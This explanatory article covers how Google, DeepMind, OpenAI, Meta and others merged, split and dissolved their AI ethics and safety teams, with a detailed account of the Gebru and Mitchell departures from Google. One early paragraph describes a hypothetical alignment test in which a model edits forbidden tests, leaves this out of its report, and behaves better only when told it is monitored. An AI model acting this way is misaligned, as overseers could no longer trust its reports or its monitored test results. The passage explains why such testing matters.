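# How AI companies have merged, split and closed their ethics and safety teams

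## What do responsible-AI and alignment teams do, and where do they sit in a company?

Responsible-AI and alignment teams study and try to reduce the harms of the AI systems that their own company builds. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Twitter, OpenAI and Anthropic have all employed people to do this. An early example is a research unit that DeepMind, the London laboratory owned by Google, opened in October 2017. Legassick and Harding (2017) justified the unit in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* by arguing that technology is not value neutral and that technologists must answer for its social effects.

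Companies have reorganized these teams many times since, often without dismissing anyone. Some reorganizations lead to cooperation, in which ethics and safety staff share work while each group keeps its own questions and some say over decisions. Others lead to absorption, in which everyone stays employed but another group sets the team's agenda and its original questions fade. Outsiders can hardly tell which is happening when the change is announced.

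### Two traditions

AI ethics is work on the present social harms of AI systems, such as bias, exclusion, surveillance and bad labour conditions. AI safety is work on preventing serious accidents and misuse, including catastrophic ones, as the systems grow more capable. Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make models pursue what people intend, though *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that some writers treat it as a third camp and others as a branch of ethics or of safety. "Responsible AI" is used even less consistently. Academics often use it to cover all of this work, while inside companies it has mostly meant ethics work (principles, reviews, fairness testing and documentation).

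A typical ethics task is auditing error rates across groups. Suppose a company uses a classifier, a program that sorts posts into abusive and harmless, and an auditor wants to know whether it makes mistakes equally often in two dialects. She collects 1,000 harmless posts in each and finds that the classifier wrongly flags 40 in the first dialect and 110 in the second. The false-positive rate (wrongly flagged posts divided by all harmless posts) is then 4% for the first and 11% for the second. If a tenth of the platform's harmless posts are in the second dialect, the overall rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 11% = 4.7%, and a product team that watches only the overall rate will miss the gap. Measuring the gap is easier than deciding how large a gap is tolerable, a question with no agreed answer. Ali, Christin and colleagues heard of engineers who responded to fairness tests by asking whether the pass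 mark was 80% or 85% (*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, 2023).

An alignment researcher might test whether a model deceives the people who oversee it. She gives the model a job in a simulated office, such as repairing a piece of software, and a written rule not to edit the tests that check the repair. She makes the repair hard but leaves the tests editable. After each run, she asks the model what it did and compares its answer with the log of its actions. Suppose the model edits the tests in 30 of 200 runs and omits this from its account in 12 of those 30. She then repeats the experiment, this time telling the model that a monitor is reading the log. If the editing nearly stops, the model's good behaviour may depend on being monitored, which makes reassuring results from monitored tests harder to trust.

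The auditor can work with labelled posts and the classifier's outputs. The alignment researcher needs access to the model itself before release, its full logs and a lot of computing time, so she depends more on the people who train it.

AI ethics and AI safety research share many concerns but rarely engage with each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Injustice and facial recognition were topics only in the ethics papers, and backdoor attacks and catastrophic risk only in the safety papers. Both sets dealt with opaque models, poor benchmarks, weak governance and ways of learning human values. Yet 95.4% of the papers engaged with the other field little or not at all, and only 59 combined serious engagement with a joint treatment of the problem. The share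 is approximate, because a language model sorted the papers and the two researchers' own scores matched it only loosely until they had read its reasons, but the result is lopsided enough to hold despite a fair amount of error. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found a similar divide in a network analysis of over 6,000 papers, in which the two fields are mostly separate and the links between them are fragile.

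Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's figures show that the two kinds of specialist have work in common. But university researchers wrote many of the papers in their collection, so the figures don't show what happens when both kinds work for the same employer.

### Four kinds of unit

A research team builds tests, runs studies and writes papers. Anthropic says the job of its Societal Impacts team, for example, is to measure how its model Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to one another, and to use the findings to change the model and the products. It lists the team alongside others for alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and stress-testing. A research team usually chooses its own methods and many of its questions, but it has no power over a release unless the company grants it some. It relies on the groups that train unreleased models for access to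 them, and on whoever allocates the machines for computing time. To publish, it needs permission from an internal review that managers outside the team may control.

A review body checks projects against company principles before launch, and may or may not have the power to stop them. At Google DeepMind, as of March 2026, the Responsibility and Safety Council did this under the chief operating officer and the vice-president for responsibility, while a separate AGI Safety Council under co-founder Shane Legg dealt with extreme risks from very powerful future systems. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the first council's role as evaluating projects and "advising and partnering" with the teams behind them, which is much weaker than a veto. Review bodies also depend on what project teams choose to bring them, and they need staff time more than computing power. They have little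 to publish because their verdicts are internal.

Trust and safety offices set and enforce the rules against abuse of a company's products, and compliance offices check that the company follows the law and its own policies. Other kinds of teams often end up inside these offices. Google's Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed the company's own projects, sat in a compliance office within the global affairs division, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Wired, January 2024). Lawyers also do some of this work. Three of the practitioners interviewed for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020) held legal posts that covered topics from privacy to "digital ethics". These offices often have more authority than researchers because they can suspend an account or hold back a feature that breaks a rule. They tend to get access to a product only when it is nearly finished.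 Their budgets depend on legal exposure and the volume of abuse, and they publish policies and enforcement reports more often than studies.

Embedded staff work in a research or product group and report to its manager. They have the best access because they can see designs early. Their decisions stand only as long as the manager agrees, and the manager also controls their budget and the time they have to write papers.

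Evidence on how these teams work in practice comes largely from interviews. Ali and colleagues spoke to 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, in dedicated teams as well as in trust and safety. The interviewees found their colleagues friendly, but product managers controlled the time and funds for a new dataset or a fairness test. Ethics staff had no authority to require changes before a launch, so they had to persuade the product managers. One director outside the field said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. The researchers approached more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the sample may overrepresent people with grievances. The interviews also predate most of the reorganisations at OpenAI. Still, the presence of an ethics team on a company's organisation chart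 is weak evidence that the team has the power to make decisions.

What matters more is the reporting line, the chain of managers who decide a team's budget, priorities and promotions. Reorganisations change exactly that.

### Merging, splitting, dissolving, moving

In April 2023 Google merged its two big AI laboratories, Brain and DeepMind, while responsible AI remained part of Google Research's work (Fortune, 2023). In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under a single vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

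Splitting a team means dividing its people or its subjects between units with different heads. In 2024, Google did something close to this with its responsibility work as a whole. In *Building for our AI future*, Pichai told employees that the responsible-AI teams in Google Research were moving to DeepMind and that other responsibility teams had recently moved to the central trust and safety team.

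Dissolving a team means ending it as a unit, whether or not its members are dismissed. According to the certification firm AI CERTs, OpenAI closed Superalignment, its team for controlling AI more capable than people, in May 2024 and formed a Mission Alignment team that September. The Decoder covered the closure of a third team, AGI Readiness, in October 2024. Çıtak (2026) reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that Mission Alignment lasted until February 2026, when OpenAI reassigned its members.

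Moving a team means changing who it reports to while keeping the same members. One example is the transfer of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to Google's global affairs organisation, which DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates to early September 2026.

Companies and reporters disagree over words such as "disbanded". The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior people in existing teams are each responsible for a subject such as biological or cyber risk. It is therefore safer to ask who reports to whom than to argue about whether the team was disbanded.

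### A team of thirty

A hypothetical company has a central team of 30 people, meaning a separate unit with its own head, budget and agenda. Twelve people audit products for unfair errors, 12 test models for deception, four engineers maintain the software that both groups use, and a head and a deputy run the team. The team takes part in the meeting that approves launches. Its most interesting project involves both kinds of work, because the staff suspect that a model treats dialects evenly only when it can detect that it is being audited.

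First, the company moves all 30 people into its public-policy division. They keep nearly everything they share, including their software, their memory of last year's tests and the dialect project. But the team's head now reports to someone who is responsible for government relations and may value a quick briefing over a slow experiment. The team also has to ask another division for early access to models. Little of this is noticeable until the next budget round.

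Suppose instead that the company splits the team, sending 15 people to trust and safety and 15 to the research division. Both specialities survive and perhaps improve, since the auditors now work beside the people who write the rules and the deception testers beside the people who train the models. But each half now has its own copy of the shared software, and the copies become less alike over time. The dialect project ends without anyone deciding to end it, because each department can reasonably consider it the other's responsibility. At most one half keeps the team's seat at the launch meeting.

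The company could instead disperse the staff one by one across 30 product and research groups. It would keep each person's knowledge, which is useful because an embedded auditor is there when a product is conceived. Ali and colleagues' interviewees said their advice worked best at that stage and worst just before launch. But the company would lose everything that needed a group. Nobody would have the job of maintaining the software or comparing results across products, and each of the 30 auditors would answer to a manager with a launch date to meet.

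One crude way to compare the three cases is to count the pairs of teammates who still work together. Thirty people form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs. The move preserves all 435, the division preserves 210 and the dispersal preserves none. All 30 people stay on the payroll in each case, so the company could truthfully announce that nobody had lost a job. The count understates the harm a move can do, because a team can keep all its members and still lose control over which questions it studies.

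### Five checks for cooperation or absorption

1. Who sets the agenda? Good evidence would be projects that the staff began themselves, and requests that they turned down. A team that only answers other groups' requests has lost its agenda, however busy it is.

2. Who controls staff and budget? This covers hiring, promotion and computing time. If an ethics researcher's promotion depends on a product group's targets, her manager need not forbid anything to change what she works on.

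3. Can the team delay a release? A right to advise is something else. The most convincing evidence is a launch that actually slipped because the team objected.

4. Can it publish, including results that embarrass the company? Outsiders can partly check this for themselves by counting papers. A company may also tighten secrecy for all its researchers at once, so a fall in one team's output means more when other teams' output holds steady.

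5. Are people still working on both ethics and safety questions? A definition can be enough to squeeze one of them out. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if a research community takes safety to mean only the prevention of future catastrophes, work on present systems counts as safety work only when someone can show that it lowers catastrophic risk. Fairness audits would rarely pass. The pressure can run the other way too, when urgent product complaints eat up the time of people hired to study long-term risks.

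Each check should cover both before and after the reorganisation, because many ethics teams never had the power to delay a launch and so could not have lost it in a merger. The first and last checks should count most, because absorption means a change in who sets the agenda and which questions people still work on. These two are also hard for outsiders to settle, since the only evidence may be the company's account and a former employee's. Product work can also absorb both ethics and safety teams, instead of one absorbing the other.

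### Main events, 2017 to 2026

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2017 | DeepMind | Launches its Ethics & Society research unit |
| Jun 2018 | Google | Publishes its AI Principles |
| 2019 | Microsoft | Sets up its Office of Responsible AI |
| Dec 2020 | Google | Timnit Gebru, co-lead of the Ethical AI team, leaves; she and Google dispute whether she resigned |
| Feb 2021 | Google | Dismisses Margaret Mitchell, the team's other co-lead |
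| 2021 | Anthropic | Former OpenAI employees found the company |
| Sep 2022 | Meta | Disbands its Responsible Innovation team |
| Nov 2022 | Twitter | Lays off most of its machine-learning ethics team |
| Mar 2023 | Microsoft | Closes its ethics and society team |
| Apr 2023 | Google | Merges Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind |
| Jul 2023 | OpenAI | Sets up its Superalignment team |
| Nov 2023 | Meta | Disperses its Responsible AI team |
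| Jan 2024 | Google | Restructures its Responsible Innovation review team |
| Apr 2024 | Google | Moves responsible-AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Closes Superalignment |
| Sep 2024 | OpenAI | Forms its Mission Alignment team |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI | Closes its AGI Readiness team |
| Feb 2026 | OpenAI | Dissolves Mission Alignment and reassigns its members |
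| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | Puts safety teams under a vice-president of research and safety |
| Jul 2026 | OpenAI | Divides Preparedness work by subject among existing teams; denies having disbanded the team |
| Sep 2026 | Google | Moves DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to global affairs |

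## How did the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team come to leave, and what happened to the team?

Google's Ethical AI team lost both its leaders within twelve weeks, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021. The sequence of events is unusually clear because reporters obtained emails from both sides, but the reasons for the departures are much less clear.

### A dozen people inside Google Brain

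Mitchell, who had built software that describes pictures in words, joined Google in 2016 and formed the Ethical AI team in late 2017. Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. Earlier that year, she and Joy Buolamwini had published evidence that commercial face-analysis software was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes a group of about a dozen that included sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. The team was part of Google Brain, which was then part of Google Research. Its two leaders reported to Samy Bengio, whom they came to regard as an ally. Bengio's superiors were Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, and Jeff Dean, who ran Google Research.

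The team mainly did research, and it chose its questions more freely than Google's other responsible-AI teams, which had closer ties to the business. In January 2019 Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced Model Cards, short documents that describe where a model works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division adopted them. The team also noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply feature defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. One member spoke privately with an engineer on the project, and the feature eventually stopped using gendered pronouns. With the team's help, Google limited its face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, which probably cost it some revenue, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any use.

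The team relied on persuasion for all of this. Product groups rarely assigned engineers to such work, so Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. The team set its own agenda and could usually publish, but no account of it mentions that it could delay a launch.

### What the paper argued

In September 2020, about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on large amounts of it. Google already used one, BERT, in its search engine. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month she wrote to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they began a paper that eventually had seven authors, five of them at Google.

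In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models had become too big. They started with energy use, citing an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is 57 times the roughly 5 tonnes an average person emits in a year. They added that people in places such as the Maldives suffer the effects of climate change, while developers build few such models in their languages.

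Their second argument was that a huge dataset can still represent a narrow range of people. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can narrow the data further. The makers of another dataset discarded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly sexual ones, and so also lost pages from online spaces that LGBTQ people had built for themselves. Nobody can document a dataset of that size after collecting it. Bender and colleagues therefore wanted developers to budget for documentation at the start and collect only as much text as that budget covered.

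They also argued that language models manipulate the form of language without access to its meaning. If so, researchers who pursue higher test scores may be neglecting better methods, and readers may trust fluent text because they supply the meaning themselves.

The paper surveyed earlier studies and reported no new experiments. Simonite writes that Mitchell expected it to come across as boring. An academic who saw the submitted version called it "middle of the road".

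### The order to retract

Gebru had been open about the paper. She told Dean about it in October, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department. Marian Croak, an engineering executive on one of Google's internal review panels, asked for a copy.

Dean and Gebru disagreed about whether the paper went through review properly. Dean told staff that the authors had shared it one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the draft and that the public-relations and policy staff had sent no comments in two months. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both emails. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Dean acknowledged that someone had approved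 the submission. But MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes Google researcher Nicolas Le Roux as saying that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review.

In late November Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing criticisms of the paper and told him to read it aloud to Gebru but not send it to her. According to Gebru's notes, the document contained no specific edits. It described the paper as too bleak, said it treated topics "casually", and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Gebru replied with six pages and asked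 how she could revise the paper.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia that she would remove her name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had had time to make sure that her team would not be too unsettled. In the second, sent to an internal list for women in Google Brain and their allies, she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing came of them, accused the company of silencing marginalised people, and suggested seeking pressure from outside.

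Kacholia replied the next day that Google would not meet the conditions. She wrote that the company would end Gebru's employment sooner than Gebru had proposed, because parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Gebru says that Google fired her, and Google says that it accepted her resignation. Dean wrote that Gebru had threatened to leave and "work on an end date" if Google refused her demands, and she told Bloomberg much the same in an interview that Fortune (2020) carried. She has also denied offering to resign, according to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The dispute is about whether a conditional offer to leave later counts as a resignation that an employer can accept at once. "Resignation" seems a stretch, because Gebru had proposed to leave on a date still to be agreed, and Google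 chose a different date and gave her conduct as the reason. But "fired" on its own leaves out that she had raised the possibility of leaving herself.

Dean objected that the paper ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found that its 128 references included some of that research, which its authors judged insufficient. Dastin and Dave (2021) reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* that Dean went further in February 2021, telling staff that citing environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" was a problem. An error that large would matter, but the authors could correct it.

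The demand to remove five names is harder to explain as quality control, because removing them would separate Google from the argument without fixing any citations. In a public statement that AP reported, Dean said the gaps had kept Google from being comfortable "putting Google affiliation on it", which is consistent with concern about either standards or reputation.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper. The published version lists four authors, one under the obvious pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Mitchell said through a lawyer that her name was removed on the company's orders. The three colleagues missing from the list were Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson. Bender (2021) credits them as collaborators in the slides for her talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

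### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell believed sexism and racism had contributed to Gebru's exit. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to retrieve notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. In January 2021 Google locked her out. It said an account had "exfiltrated thousands of files" and shared them with several outside accounts, according to TechCrunch (2021).

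Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February. In a statement that Axios published in full in *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company alleged "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell responded that "most of that is news to me", CNN reported in *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team* (2021). She wrote on Twitter that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Taking colleagues' private data would be serious whatever the motive, but outsiders cannot see the files, so they cannot tell whether Google described them fairly.

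### Ten teams under Marian Croak

The day before, Google had announced a Responsible AI Research and Engineering Center of Expertise under Croak, the executive who had asked to read Gebru's paper. Ten teams working on ethics, fairness and accessibility, including the rest of Ethical AI, now reported to Croak, who reported to Dean. Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, according to Fortune.

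This met one of the team's demands. In a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai on 16 December, the researchers had asked him to remove Kacholia from their reporting line, the radio station WCLK (2020) reported. They had also asked for Gebru's return at a higher level, for apologies from Kacholia and Dean, and for a public commitment to academic integrity, according to Fortune. Gebru did not return. Dean told staff that Google should have handled the matter "with more sensitivity".

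Several members of the team learned of the new structure from a Bloomberg story on the evening of 17 February. An employee told CNN that a meeting the next day confirmed it and that morale was "pretty low". Another said they were "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", according to Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*. Mitchell, still locked out, tweeted that her team had been taken from her.

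In an interview by Moghadam (2021), *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, Croak presented her task partly as peacemaking. She asked "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" and hoped for a more diplomatic conversation. VentureBeat noted that she mentioned self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as possible areas of work, but never large language models. The interview was a short promotional video, so it is weak evidence of her research agenda, but the omission is striking given what had just happened.

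Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details* (2022) gives better evidence on whether the centre produced cooperation. Tulsee Doshi, the centre's head of product, said that common leadership had opened more lines of communication, and that staff were building tools to produce Model Cards more automatically. Product groups could therefore still use one of the old team's ideas. Alex Hanna, a former senior researcher on the team, said that the scope of the work had not expanded. Dylan Baker, a former engineer there, saw a push for research that did not change products. Blake Lemoine, who worked in the centre, said that YouTube and Safe Search asked for ethics reviews but that no product group was required to, and that his colleagues had to pitch ethics as a way to improve products.

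The accounts suggest that the responsible-AI teams cooperated to some extent but gained little new power over anyone else. Lemoine's account is perhaps the most useful here because he described a team that others could ignore, even though he thought Google was "heading in the right direction."

### Protest, departures and new review rules

Within two days of Gebru's exit, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 outsiders had signed a protest letter, by MIT Technology Review's count. By late February, nearly 2,700 employees had signed it. Far fewer employees quit. CNN counted two who had left over Gebru's treatment by 19 February, and Simonite names David Baker, a director with 16 years at the company, among those who resigned publicly.

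Bengio announced his resignation on 6 April, after 14 years of AI work at Google, and went to Apple. His farewell email did not mention Gebru or Mitchell, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). The February reorganisation had already cut his responsibilities, so their departures were not his only possible reason for leaving.

Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai, and the organisers of the main conference on fairness and technology dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant.

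The protest also drew attention to Google's control over what its researchers published. Three employees told Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin that a "sensitive topics" review had begun in June 2020. It required researchers to consult legal, policy and public-relations staff before studying any of dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services. Reviewers had asked researchers to soften what they wrote about Google technology in at least three papers. One manager told researchers studying recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", and the researchers removed every reference to Google products. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

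Another of the papers was about language models that leak personal data from their training text. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, wrote to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021 that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and made the authors delete references to Google technology. Google told Dastin and Dave that it had no issue with the topic and had edited the paper thoroughly because some legal terms were inaccurate.

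At a staff meeting that month, Dean admitted that the sensitive-topics review "is and was confusing". Google promised that by the middle of the year it would have a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. When Hanna left a year later, she still thought that the review was arbitrary and that a paper's outcome depended on its reviewer. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed anything.

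In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. Meredith Whittaker, an organiser of the 2018 staff walkouts, told Tech Brew at the time that Google wanted researchers who would not ask questions that "might perturb the company's bottom line". A year later Google gave no headcount. Croak said the teams were still growing, and Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened".

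By June 2021 Gebru was raising money for an independent institute modelled on the Ethical AI team and on Black in AI, a network she had co-founded. She wanted to give researchers an alternative to military or Google money. The institute became the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR). Hanna and Dylan Baker, also from the Ethical AI team, joined it after leaving Google in February 2022. The team members who stayed at Google were still in Google Research, whose responsible-AI teams moved to Google DeepMind in 2024.

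### One dispute, or a limit on criticism?

There is a decent case that this was an isolated dispute that went badly wrong. Researchers at Google told Simonite that managers often had concerns about AI papers and that authors could usually work through them. Gebru had a history of confrontation with management, particularly over the treatment of women, and a colleague called her behaviour "very far outside the norm". Google said managers had withheld details of the feedback partly because they feared she would spread it around the company. With a different author, or without the second email, the argument might well have ended in a revised paper. Google's stated grounds for dismissing Mitchell were also unrelated to her research.

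But the restrictions on research began before the dispute and continued after it. The sensitive-topics review started three months before Gebru contacted Bender, and Carlini complained about lawyers' edits two months after Gebru left. Her temperament cannot explain changes to other people's papers. An employee who knew the review process told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising, the oldest and most powerful parts of the company. In May 2021, Google announced that language models would become more central to search.

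The rival explanation, that research critical of a company's main product cannot last inside it, still goes too far. Google published the paper on leaked training data, though with edits. Gebru's study of face analysis covered Microsoft's software while she worked for Microsoft, and the laboratory there promoted press coverage of it on its homepage. Face analysis was hardly Microsoft's main business, however, so this example does not test the claim where it is strongest. A proper test would be a paper that criticised a company's core technology, named its product and carried the company's name. The Stochastic Parrots draft met all three conditions, but Google's name was then removed from it.

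The evidence suggests that Google's researchers could study the harms of its central technology, but managers and lawyers had the final say over what was published under the company's name. A team that expected to make that decision itself was bound to come into conflict with them eventually, but the conflict did not have to end with both leaders losing their jobs.

Other causes may have contributed. Gebru blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. Some people suspected a turf battle, in which responsible-AI groups closer to the product teams felt she and her co-authors were encroaching on their subject. Dean wrote that he and Kacholia had made the final decision on the paper, but it is still unknown who first objected to it or why.

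## Where did Google's responsibility work go between 2017 and 2026?

While the Ethical AI team worked inside Google Research, DeepMind had an ethics unit in London, and a team called Responsible Innovation checked projects across Google against the company's AI Principles. Google has since moved much of this work at least once. In April 2024 it moved its responsible-AI researchers closer to the people who build its models, but in August 2026 it told a team of about 90 that they would be moving away from the model builders.

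### An ethics unit with fellows from both traditions

DeepMind opened DeepMind Ethics & Society in October 2017 with eight employees and six outside fellows, and expected it to grow to 25 within a year, International Business Times UK reported. Verity Harding, who had led public policy for Google's European business, ran it with Sean Legassick, a technology consultant. DeepMind had been planning the unit for more than 18 months. The company was also facing criticism for its use of health data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017).

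Legassick and Harding wanted the unit to show engineers how to apply ethics in their work and to help the public foresee and shape the effects of AI. It would do its own research and fund other people's. Its first fellows included Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* argued that AI could one day replace humans as the dominant form of life. Its first partners included the AI Now Institute at New York University, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, International Business Times reported. On paper, the unit covered both AI ethics and AI safety three years before Google's dispute with Gebru.

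That is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, because a fellow can lend their name and give advice without sharing any work with the other fellows. The research that Legassick and Harding singled out for praise was all on the ethics side: Julia Angwin's study of racism in criminal-justice algorithms, and Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo's work on AI's effects on social systems. The unit had its own agenda and planned to publish from 2018, but its founders described no role for it in approving or stopping DeepMind's projects.

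It is unclear when or how the unit ended. Its name no longer appears in Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, which lists teams for technical safety, ethics, governance, security and public engagement. Because the list includes an ethics team, DeepMind may have renamed or merged the unit instead of closing it.

### Who reviews DeepMind's work?

DeepMind's leaders also wanted more independence from Google than an ethics unit could give them. They proposed options including a partial spin-out and the kind of legal structure that non-profit groups use. Invezz (2021) reported that neither idea made financial sense for the parent company, because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million and was still covering its losses. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told employees on a video call that the negotiations had failed and that an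 ethics board of mostly Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

DeepMind has since described two councils of its own, and how they relate to that board is not public. The older one seems to be the Responsibility and Safety Council, which DeepMind calls "longstanding". DeepMind names only the two executives who chair it, Lila Ibrahim and Helen King. The council covers DeepMind's own research and its outside collaborations.

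Shane Legg's AGI Safety Council has a narrower subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the council analyses the risks of such systems and recommends safety measures. It also helps the other council review AGI projects.

The safety council, which was responsible for extreme risks, was still settling its procedures in the spring of 2024. DeepMind was then looking for a manager to run the council's operations and write the analyses behind its decisions. Google DeepMind's job advertisement, *AGI Safety Manager*, describes the post as the council's first operational hire and says that the successful candidate would help define the council's role and the way it worked.

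The new manager would join DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team, so a responsibility team would do the staff work for a council that deals with catastrophic risks. The two councils would share some reviews but cover separate subjects. This arrangement fits the definition of cooperation quite well, although job descriptions cannot show how well it worked.

The councils' powers look modest. DeepMind's descriptions of them give no example of a project that either one stopped. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a third body, DeepMind's Launch Review forum, has the power to approve model releases. In the same passage, Google describes an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet board members, which makes recommendations about long-term risks and opportunities, but does not mention the two older councils. They may well advise the Launch Review forum, though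 Google does not say there who sits on the forum or whether it needs anyone's agreement.

A council that checks projects against principles also depends on what the principles forbid. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). After that, a reviewer who objected to a weapons project had to argue from more general wording. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent over two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June. He said that the deal was the trigger and that months of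 internal advocacy had achieved nothing. It is not publicly known whether either council reviewed the agreement.

### Responsible Innovation and its 500 reviews

Google's best-known review body, the Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), worked outside DeepMind. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, an earlier Pentagon contract. She had led user research in trust and safety, then helped write the AI Principles. Her staff included specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*.

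The team ran the review process day to day and made the initial assessments. After Google's first 100 reviews, Kent Walker, the senior vice-president for global affairs, said most had been in line with the principles, WinBuzzer reported. Some reviews had changed Google's research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading software.

Specialist groups handled some subjects themselves. Google's Health Ethics Committee, for example, set a policy for winding down the Covid-19 Community Mobility Reports, which tracked changes in people's movements, if data quality fell. The cloud division set a similar policy for a Covid-19 forecasting tool. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* also describes a separate review process the company created for consumer hardware.

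In 2022 Google expanded the Responsible Innovation team and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, part of global affairs, the division that also does Google's lobbying. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* gives the reason as "more centralized governance". The move did not make the team's reviews compulsory, although a compliance office can often insist on things that an ethics team can only suggest. Most product teams could still choose whether to ask for a review, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, though Gennai encouraged them to ask early.

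Many product teams asked for reviews. In 2023 about 30 people carried out more than 500, or roughly ten a week. Even if the staff did nothing else, each review got less than three weeks of one person's time on average, though some presumably took an afternoon and others months. The total doesn't show how often a review changed a product.

One of the reviews covered Bard, the chatbot that Google built in answer to ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported that some of the employees Google had asked to test it thought it "worse than useless" and "a pathological liar". According to Gizmodo's summary of the Bloomberg report, Google's leaders, including Gennai, overruled team members who wanted to hold it back. This account comes from current and former employees, and a leader can have good reasons for disagreeing with her reviewers. If it is accurate, Google did review Bard, but the people with the authority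 to act on the objections decided to launch anyway.

Google broke up the team in January 2024. Gennai left her post as its leader, and Sara Tangdall, its lead specialist in AI Principles ethics, went to the software company Salesforce. About 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety, which was also in global affairs, and the rest stayed where they were. No layoffs were reported. In a team of 30, 27 people would have moved and three stayed, so 354 of the original 435 pairs of colleagues would still have worked together.

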